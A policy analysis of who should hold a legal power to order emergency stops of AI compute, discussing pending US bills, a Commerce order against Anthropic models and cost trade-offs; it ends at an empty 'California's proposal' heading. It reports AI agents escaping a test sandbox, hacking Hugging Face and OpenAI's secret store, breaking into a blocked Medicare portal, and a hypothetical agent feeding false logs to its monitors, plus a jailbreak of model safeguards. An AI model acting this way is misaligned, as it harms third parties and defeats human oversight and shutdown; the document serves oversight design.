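# Who should hold the emergency power to stop an AI compute facility

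## What an emergency stop order over AI compute is and who could give it

An emergency stop order is a binding government order to immediately halt some or all of the computing at an AI facility, before the company concerned gets a hearing. The postponed hearing makes this an emergency power, because American agencies normally give a company notice and a chance to answer before they impose anything costly on it. At the start of December 2026, the United States had no statute written for this purpose, though several bills were pending. Anyone drafting or judging such a law has to decide who gives the order. The main candidates are one agency head, a commission that decides by vote, the president, and a standing board of technical specialists.

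A compute facility is a data center, or a cluster of machines within one, that a company uses to train or run large AI models. In training, thousands of specialized chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running a model, which engineers also call serving or inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests from people or other software. One building can house both kinds of work, often for several unrelated customers, since many developers rent computing from a cloud company.

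### What an order could halt

An order to stop a training run is the easiest to undo. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so a stopped run can resume from the last saved copy, and the main loss is idle time on expensive chips. Models already in use keep running.

An order to stop serving AI models affects customers immediately, and it can affect customers the order doesn't cover. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic said that the US government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer instead of trying to sort users by nationality, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Access did not return until around July 1, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to Zafar's *Anthropic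 Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). A drafter who wants to allow narrow stops therefore has to ask whether the company can carry them out.

An order can also cover only part of the hardware, such as the chips allotted to one model or one customer. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would allow partial measures, from blocking suspicious accounts to cutting a model's share of computing power, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

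Cutting the electricity is the least selective option because it stops every customer's work in the building. It works only if the order covers the backup generators as well as the grid connection. The model's weights stay in storage, and a copy held elsewhere can keep running.

Because copies of a model can run elsewhere, it matters whom a stop order binds. An order to a facility's operator stops the machines there, no matter whose model is on them. An order to a developer can apply to a model in more than one data center, but only if the law covers that model. The main federal bills direct orders at developers, which can leave some models out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in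 an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released, while the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems offered to outside users. A power to stop the facility itself would apply whether or not the model was on the market.

### The order, its trigger and the means of carrying it out

The phrase "kill switch" covers an order, a trigger and a means of stopping the machines, which a statute has to provide for separately. The order is a legal act in which an authorized official tells a company to stop. The trigger is the set of facts that must hold before the official may give the order. The means are what technicians then do to the machines.

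Either an event or a forecast can trigger a stop order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a defined incident must already have occurred, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the oversight of advanced AI, would let the commerce secretary act on a finding that a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The choice of who holds the power matters more when the trigger is a forecast, because two competent officials may judge the same risk differently, whereas investigators can verify an event, at least in principle.

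Both kinds of trigger also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and detection is still unreliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports Anthropic's own figures for its automated monitoring, which was tested ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An alarm from a company is therefore useful evidence for whoever holds a stop power, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

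Advanced AI systems run across many computers, as Axios notes, so they have no single off switch. Companies are building layered procedures to stop them. OpenAI overhauled its own after the Hugging Face breach. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, lets an operator halt a single request, a single agent or a whole company account. A government order would normally work through tools of this kind. Even the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the company to carry out the order and give officials no direct access to its servers.

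SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required certain developers to keep the ability to fully shut down a model, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Such a requirement does not by itself settle who outside the company may order a shutdown.

The design of the switch can change what happens when officials fail to decide. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid authorization, a sort of operating license. If a government body issued these licenses and could not decide whether to renew them, the facility would stop when they expired, whereas it would keep running if the body had to order a stop and could not decide.

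### Who could hold the power

The holder is the official or body that the law empowers to give the order. Each of the four candidates has a familiar strength and a familiar weakness:

- A single-head agency, such as the Department of Commerce under its secretary, can decide as soon as one person has the facts, but nobody else in the agency has the authority to overrule that person's mistake.
- A multi-member commission, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes its members persuade one another before they act, but it needs a vote, and the vote may come late or not at all.
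- The president can bring the whole executive branch behind an order and answers to the voters for it, but many other matters compete for the president's attention and political interests can weigh on the choice.
- A technical board, meaning a permanent body of specialists, is best placed to understand the evidence, but voters have no hold on its members and the law may let it only recommend.

The central trade-off is between speed and checking. Giving the power to one person lowers the chance of a missed stop (a warranted halt that never comes), because one person can act sooner than five. It also lets one person's panic, misreading or grudge cause a wrongful stop (an unwarranted halt). Several people who must agree are harder to rush into a stop, but they take time to assemble and may keep asking for more evidence while the emergency gets worse.

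A secretary is also easier to hold accountable than a commission. Congress knows whom to summon after a secretary makes a bad decision, but when a commission fails to act, each member can say that he or she was ready to vote and the others were not. Congress has faced this choice before with nuclear reactors, and a 1980 reorganization plan gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's emergency functions to its chairman.

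As that plan suggests, a statute can divide the work among several candidates. Four administrative terms describe most of the ways to do this.

Delegation means that the holder transfers all or part of the power to a deputy, a fellow member or the staff. It is the usual way to ensure that someone can act when a secretary is asleep, ill or on an aircraft. But the person who gives the order may then be someone whom neither Congress nor the public had in mind.

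A quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a commission's vote to be valid. If a five-seat commission has a quorum of three and two seats are vacant, all three remaining members must take part. If one of them cannot be reached, the commission cannot lawfully decide anything, so it can lose its emergency power without anyone having voted to give it up.

Confirmation means that a second body decides, within a set time, whether to continue or lift a stop order already in force. This lets one person halt the machines immediately and a larger group decide within days whether they stay off. Drafters have to specify whether the order lapses or stands if the second body does nothing.

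Removal protection means an official can be dismissed only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Without it, a holder of the stop power who halts a favored company's facility, or refuses to halt a disfavored one's, may be dismissed the same day. But the protection also makes it harder to replace a holder who fails to act in an emergency.

### The state of US law in late 2026

The federal government has no statute designed for stopping AI compute, but it can use other laws. Its June directive to Anthropic relied on export controls, which govern the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners. National Law Review describes the directive as the first known US use of those powers against a particular frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. Two models went offline as a result. But the legal basis had little to do with stopping computation, and Anthropic said it had received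 no detailed written support for the government's position. Export controls would also be poorly suited to stopping a domestic training run, since the developer could probably continue with only American staff.

The White House's main step of the autumn was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the one-page accord's four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according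 to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), although Trump called it morally binding. It also does not set up a common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers includes a public official with power to order a halt, so the decision to stop stays with the company. The accord's only statement on legislation is that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

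Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, or until the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the October 4 announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the group's charter calls for recommendations on strengthening the federal response to incidents under existing authorities. That suggests better use of current law more than a new stop power. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches, which would at least help a future holder of the stop power learn of an emergency. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-author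 of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the initiative had no durable strategy authorized by Congress.

Two bills in Congress would give the emergency power to a cabinet secretary. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the secretary of homeland security, and the FRONTIER Act to the secretary of commerce. Neither had become law by December 1. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, Broadband Breakfast reported, and its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the session ended on January 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author. Bills not passed by January 3 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers but Trump can still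 veto bills.

A third bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. This pause would be a standing prohibition, so nobody would have to order it in an emergency.

California may move sooner. In November an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, and legislators can propose bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

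## How fast the order must come and what each mistake costs

Drafters who name a cabinet secretary in a bill are assuming that an official will have time to act. If a runaway AI system would do most of its damage within minutes, no official could read an alarm and decide soon enough, so requiring an automatic shutdown would be better. A single official can act in time if the danger allows several hours, and a commission can if it allows several days. Drafters should therefore decide how fast the order must come, and at least roughly estimate the harm from a missed stop and from a wrongful one, before choosing who holds the power.

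The delay between the start of the harm and the halt has five stages:

- Detection lasts until somebody notices that a system is misbehaving.
- Attribution lasts until investigators know which system is responsible and whose machines it runs on.
- Decision lasts until the holder, having seen the evidence, orders a stop or declines to.
- Delivery is the time that messages spend in transit, both the warning on its way to the holder and the order on its way to the operator.
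- Execution lasts until technicians have stopped every copy that the order covers.

Who holds the power mostly affects the decision stage. Two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, were documented well enough to estimate roughly how long the stages took. No government ordered a stop in either incident, so it is more useful to ask what an official with that power could have done.

### The Hugging Face attack

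The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out of their isolated test environment and onto the public internet on July 8. Their first confirmed extraction of data from a Hugging Face server was at 4:38 a.m. on July 11 (all times are UTC), and by 12:50 a.m. on July 13 they were downloading source code.

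Hugging Face noticed the attack and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, but did not know who was behind it. By the time it disclosed the breach on July 16, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but still had no suspect, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

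A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal research systems at 12:03 p.m. on July 19, a little over eight days after the first theft. Attribution took another day and depended partly on luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's investigators had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

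OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs at 5:37 p.m. on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that delay, at 2:43 p.m., the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's store. By 4:00 they controlled an underlying machine, and by 4:48 they had created an administrator account. They completed one of the test's challenges three minutes before the shutdown began.

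Carrying out the shutdown took even longer. OpenAI's teams reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work using that family of models, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and running of the model mainly responsible. The teams then found one more saved version from the same family, which they shut down on July 29. Only one company was involved, and it wanted to stop the models and had full access to its own machines.

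Between July 11 and July 13, even a federal official who could order a stop within one minute of being asked would not have known which facility to name. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not its origin, while OpenAI had the machines but didn't know about the attack. Better investigation might have helped more than giving the power to someone who could act faster. Hugging Face's evidence included the network name of an OpenAI server, so an agency that could compare both companies' records might have made the connection before July 20.

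A faster decision could have saved at most the five and a half hours on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. To save that much time, OpenAI would have had to pass on the alert immediately, when nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. OpenAI has since adopted a 30-minute pause rule. If that rule had covered this alert, staff would have had to pause the runs at around 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. That would have saved nearly as much time without any government involvement.

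OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. By then the agents had administrator control of an internal service that supplies software packages. After that service crashed, OpenAI discovered the intrusion on July 5 and took the service offline. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

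OpenAI's staff made these decisions quickly and, in hindsight, wrongly. A government official might not have done better on June 27, having less technical information than the people on call, but would have had no experiment to protect. The episode shows that a missed stop can come from a quick misjudgment as well as from a slow process.

There is little independent evidence on this point. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of July 7 to July 13. The account of the June decision and of the response from July 19 onward comes from OpenAI itself, as does the claim that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Monitors that a company improves after an attack can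 be expected to catch that attack. But if the claim is even roughly right, better detection would have prevented the breach, while a faster decision on July 19 could not have.

OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically when on-call staff do not answer. According to Axios, the company says its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. If companies succeed in building this, a public official will rarely be the first to react. The official's power will matter when the company's own shutdown system fails or the company decides not to use it.

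### The Medicare portal

The second incident was slower and did much less damage. On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. After a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in and read non-public files.

Nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, 55 days later, after reviewing its agents' past activity, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The government's own systems never detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

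OpenAI had found the breach in its own records, so attribution was easy, but the company waited 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It said the delay was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to report sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The holder of a stop power would be similarly tempted to wait for more information, with more at stake.

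The way the warning was delivered then added days to the delay. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10 in an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it in a daily check about 35 hours later. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said the inbox attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until September 19.

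A faster holder would have changed nothing here, because OpenAI reported no sign that its agent had kept any access to the portal, so by September there was no attack left to stop. The harm was also small. The portal held no individual patient data, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the warning took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. If the breach had been dangerous and ongoing, that delay would have been a reason not to place the stop power at that level. A drafter can easily address this delay by requiring companies to report incidents within a fixed number of hours to a contact point that is staffed day and night and can reach the holder directly.

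Two incidents at one company are a poor sample. Both came to light after the harm was over, so a quick decision may matter more than it appears to from these cases. Speed would matter more if a dangerous system were still running when officials learned where it was.

### How quickly officials could lawfully act today

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes such a case. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The main federal bills aim at the model's original developer, but an order to that developer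 would have no effect because it controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware.

The white paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder. Each rung comes into play if the ones above it in the table fail.

| Rung | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company deploying the model |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network and cancellation of credentials | The developer or the cloud provider |
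| 3 | Shutdown of the model | The developer |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | The data center operator |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the operator of the shared data center |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government |

Public officials appear only on rung 6, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a system's power quickly. If the companies refuse to act, the realistic route to a shutdown is a court order against the data center operator, which would take time. The existing legal authorities for the compelled disconnection on rung 5 are ill-suited, untested or both. In a national catastrophe, officials might disregard the legal obstacles, so the white paper concentrates on a moderately dangerous system in a known place.

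An emergency stop order over a facility would fill the gap at rung 4 by letting an official require within an hour what only a judge can require today. The gap is already known. CNAS (2025), the think tank behind the 2024 proposal for licensed chips, found that the federal government's AI Action Plan left questions about authorities and implementation unanswered.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, relies on penalties of up to $20 million a day against a company that defies a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company with more than about $7.3 billion in annual revenue takes in more than $20 million a day, so paying the penalty might cost it less than obeying.

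But the decision can also fail. The white paper gives four reasons the upper rungs might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI system has compromised the developer's tools, or people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. Naming a holder in advance addresses the last of these, and a power to compel addresses the developer's unwillingness. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could cause all four failures on purpose, by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. So the holder needs at least one source of evidence that does not pass through the suspect system or its operator's logs.

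People may find it hard to agree that control has been lost, because the usual definition calls for judgment. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues adopt that definition and distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary malfunction, where officials have an owner they can order to act.

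People could disagree about when oversight stopped being adequate in the Hugging Face case. It might have been May 26, when agents first got around a block on internet access; June 26, when they gained administrator control of an internal service; or July 11, when they took another company's data. If a statute used RAND's wording as its trigger, the holder of the power would have to decide when that point was reached. A drafter who wants faster decisions could list specific events instead, but the list might omit the event that occurs.

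In RAND's advice, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers prepare before any alarm by building strong safety cultures and designing systems to be secure from the start. The June 27 decision to let the test continue suggests why culture matters, since OpenAI's tool had raised the alarm and its staff had the means to stop the run. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little work addresses the period after control is lost, and proposes a framework that starts with containing the system and neutralizing the threat.

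### Putting a price on each mistake

A simple formula can show how speed and accuracy trade against each other. For each alarm that reaches the holder:

Expected loss = π[(1 − s)H + s·h·t] + (1 − π)·f·C

The values below are invented for illustration. They are not estimates of any real danger.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| π | Chance that the alarm is real | 0.1 |
| s | Chance that the holder orders a stop when one is warranted | 0.8 |
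| f | Chance that the holder orders a stop when none is warranted | 0.2 |
| t | Hours until the order | 2 |
| h | Harm per hour before the order | $50 million |
| H | Harm if nobody ever stops the system | $10 billion |
| C | Cost of a wrongful stop | $500 million |

With these values, a single official's expected loss is about $298 million per alarm. One alarm in ten is real. The official has a 20 percent chance of missing a real alarm, which costs $10 billion, and an 80 percent chance of correctly stopping the facility after two hours and $100 million of harm. The expected loss from a real alarm is therefore $2.08 billion, which adds $208 million to the average across all alarms. When the alarm is false, the official has a 20 percent chance of wrongly stopping the facility, which costs $500 million and adds the remaining $90 million.

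Missed stops account for $200 million of that and delay for only $8 million. Under these assumptions, each extra hour before the order costs $4 million, and each percentage-point drop in the chance that the official orders a warranted stop costs $9.9 million, so it would be worth waiting more than two hours to gain one point of reliability. But if the harm runs at $500 million an hour, each hour of waiting costs $40 million and a point of reliability is worth only $9 million, so the same wait would be a serious mistake. A drafter who has not settled h cannot say which kind of holder is better. A commission would change t, s and f, and a second body that reviewed each order soon after it took effect would mainly reduce C.

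The official's judgment has value only if enough of the alarms are real. With the original values, stopping at every alarm would lose $460 million per alarm on average and never stopping would lose $1 billion, so the official does better than either rule. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, the official's expected loss falls to about $120 million, but never stopping would lose $100 million. The country would then be better off without the power unless the official stopped a facility in fewer than about 16 percent of false alarms.

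The formula treats harm as growing at a steady rate, but Willison notes that the agents at Hugging Face went from running code on one part of its systems to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. An hour saved early in such an attack prevents more harm than an hour saved later. The formula also treats speed and accuracy as separate, although an official who waits usually has better evidence.

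The example also assumes that an order works. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting power is unlikely to help against a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. If half of all warranted orders failed for such reasons, the expected loss would rise from $298 million to $694 million. No plausible gain in decision speed would offset that increase, which supports their complaint that implementation is neglected.

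The formula also leaves out how one alarm affects the next. After a costly wrongful stop, companies may report fewer incidents, and the official may hesitate when the next alarm is real. And it assigns the same loss to an honest error as to a stop ordered to punish a political opponent, though the second would damage public trust much more.

H is the hardest number to defend. With the example's values, an official who wanted to minimize expected loss should order a stop whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds about 5 percent. If H is $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, that threshold drops to about 0.05 percent, and almost any alarm would justify shutting a facility down. A drafter who believes the worst outcome could be that bad needs another way to limit the power, such as requiring a fresh decision to extend a stop past a set time.

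## Giving the power to one agency head

Both House bills that would create a federal stop power give it to a cabinet secretary. A cabinet secretary also issued the June directive to Anthropic, the closest the government has come to a real stop order. A single agency head is therefore the usual American choice. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the events around the June directive, and the record of an aviation official who held a similar power in 2019 provide enough evidence to test that choice.

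### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The text that Representative Lieu's office published in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lays down five steps for an emergency order:

1. The secretary of homeland security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps companies and public bodies defend their networks.
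2. The secretary consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.
3. The secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
4. The secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the nature and immediacy of the incident.
5. The company obeys, saves the model's weights and operating records, tells users how the order affects them, and confirms that it has complied. CISA then checks by audit or inspection.

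In federal statutes, "acting through" usually means that the lower official does the work and the secretary keeps the authority. CISA's staff would gather the evidence and draft the order, but their director could not issue it alone. The bill has no rule for when the director disagrees with the secretary.

The duty to consult is also a limited check, because neither of the other two officials has to agree. But the clause makes no exception for urgent cases. If the secretary acted at 3 a.m. without reaching the director of national intelligence, the company could argue in court that the order was invalid. A drafter can avoid this by letting the secretary consult within a few hours after issuing the order.

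Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system's unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

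An investigator can count only the deaths and the damage. To apply the other criteria, the secretary has to judge what a system was trying to do or hide, and experts may disagree about that. The requirement that an incident "has occurred" therefore leaves more room for judgment than it seems to. It also lets the secretary act before anyone is hurt, because a system that pursues an unintended goal has already caused an incident. But much ordinary misbehavior might also qualify, such as an AI office assistant deleting files it was supposed to sort. The main protection against a drastic response to a small incident is the rule that the order must be proportionate.

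The secretary could not act on a forecast alone. The bill mentions "a credible risk of a covered incident" only when it describes the graduated measures that companies may have to be able to take. The emergency clause would not apply to a model that had done nothing wrong so far, even if CISA had strong evidence that it would help its users attack the power grid next week.

The clause lists four actions the secretary may order: stopping a model from answering requests, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the model down. The list doesn't include halting a training run. It is only illustrative, so the secretary could try to order a halt anyway, but the bill covers systems "developed" with computing worth more than $100 million, and a company could argue that a half-trained model hasn't been developed yet.

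### What the July text leaves out

The order has no expiry date. A company may ask the secretary to reconsider and may go to court, but otherwise the order stands until the secretary withdraws it.

The bill also doesn't name a substitute. If nobody can reach the secretary, the department would have to rely on its general rules for delegation and succession. Those rules work better for a vacancy than for a secretary who is out of contact for two hours.

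The secretary's power doesn't cover most facility owners. A company is covered only if it operates a qualifying AI system (or a product that includes one), offers it to outside users, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that only rents out a building or chips doesn't meet these conditions. In the Brown University scenario, a mid-sized firm's agent attacks hospitals from a shared data center. The secretary could not order the data center's owner to stop, and probably could not order the firm to stop either, since it would likely earn too little to be covered.

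The revenue test might even exclude the newest models. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so if "such technology" means one particular model, the developer would not be covered for it. CISA could close this gap by rule, because the bill tells the secretary to update the definitions every year. But if the rule came late, a court might have to settle the question during an emergency.

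Two other provisions would slow the secretary down. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. Under a grace clause, a violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause has no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose shutdown tool failed during an attack could have 30 days to repair it before facing a penalty.

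The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast notes that a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had been on the public internet since July 8. But OpenAI could point to "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Broadband Breakfast also doubts that the bill would apply because OpenAI had not released the model, but this objection seems less serious. The bill defines a covered technology by its development cost and does not require its release, and OpenAI sells other models that should make it a covered company. A drafter could resolve the testing question by ending the exemption as soon as a system affects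 a computer outside the test.

If the bill is still in committee when the session ends on January 3, Lieu will be well placed to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18, and they will hold at least 259 seats in the next House, according to Lau and colleagues.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 12

In June, Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, cut off foreign users' access to two AI models. Although he did not stop a compute facility, the episode is the best available guide to how a secretary might use the power to stop one, because one official gave the order, it took effect immediately, and the company had no hearing.

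Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

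According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed official similarly told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

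At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Lutnick. Such a letter is private and imposes a new license requirement on one company. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Commerce gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Within hours Anthropic had removed both models for all users, but its other models stayed available.

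Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order applied to citizens of every foreign country and that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is handed over.

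Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote three days after the order that its legal basis was at least plausible, but he criticized it as a "standardless export letter" resting on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. He argued that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch models on and off. His mention of personality conflicts had some basis, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

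The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which exposed minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its older and weaker models. Outsiders had little evidence to weigh against Anthropic's own tests, so they could not judge whether the stop was wrongful.

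CEPA, a Washington policy institute, argues that the order hurt the people who use such models to defend computer networks and angered European governments. A company with staff in Canada that relied on Fable sued on June 23 to have the order set aside.

Lutnick eased the order on June 26, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos again. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," he wrote in a letter obtained by the Washington Examiner (*US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days.

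By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. Lutnick said he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to a Reuters report carried by DW.

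Some of these commitments may be good policy, but no law required them. Anthropic made them while the official it was negotiating with could keep its best models switched off for as long as he liked. The company had also just filed for a public share offering, which Fortune (2026) notes the risk of another shutdown could have hindered. An emergency power without an end date therefore also gives a secretary bargaining power over a company, even if the secretary does not intend it.

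Other officials had little formal chance to object. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick could take two models offline worldwide with his signature alone, but when a company applies for a license to export a single item, the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application.

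The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorized this order. Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards, but the model had not sabotaged, hidden or damaged anything, or pursued a goal of its own. But the bill does not limit the use of export controls, so a future secretary could avoid its conditions by sending another letter. A drafter who wants the conditions to apply to every emergency halt should either make the new power the only way to order one or attach the same conditions to the other ways.

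### California's proposal

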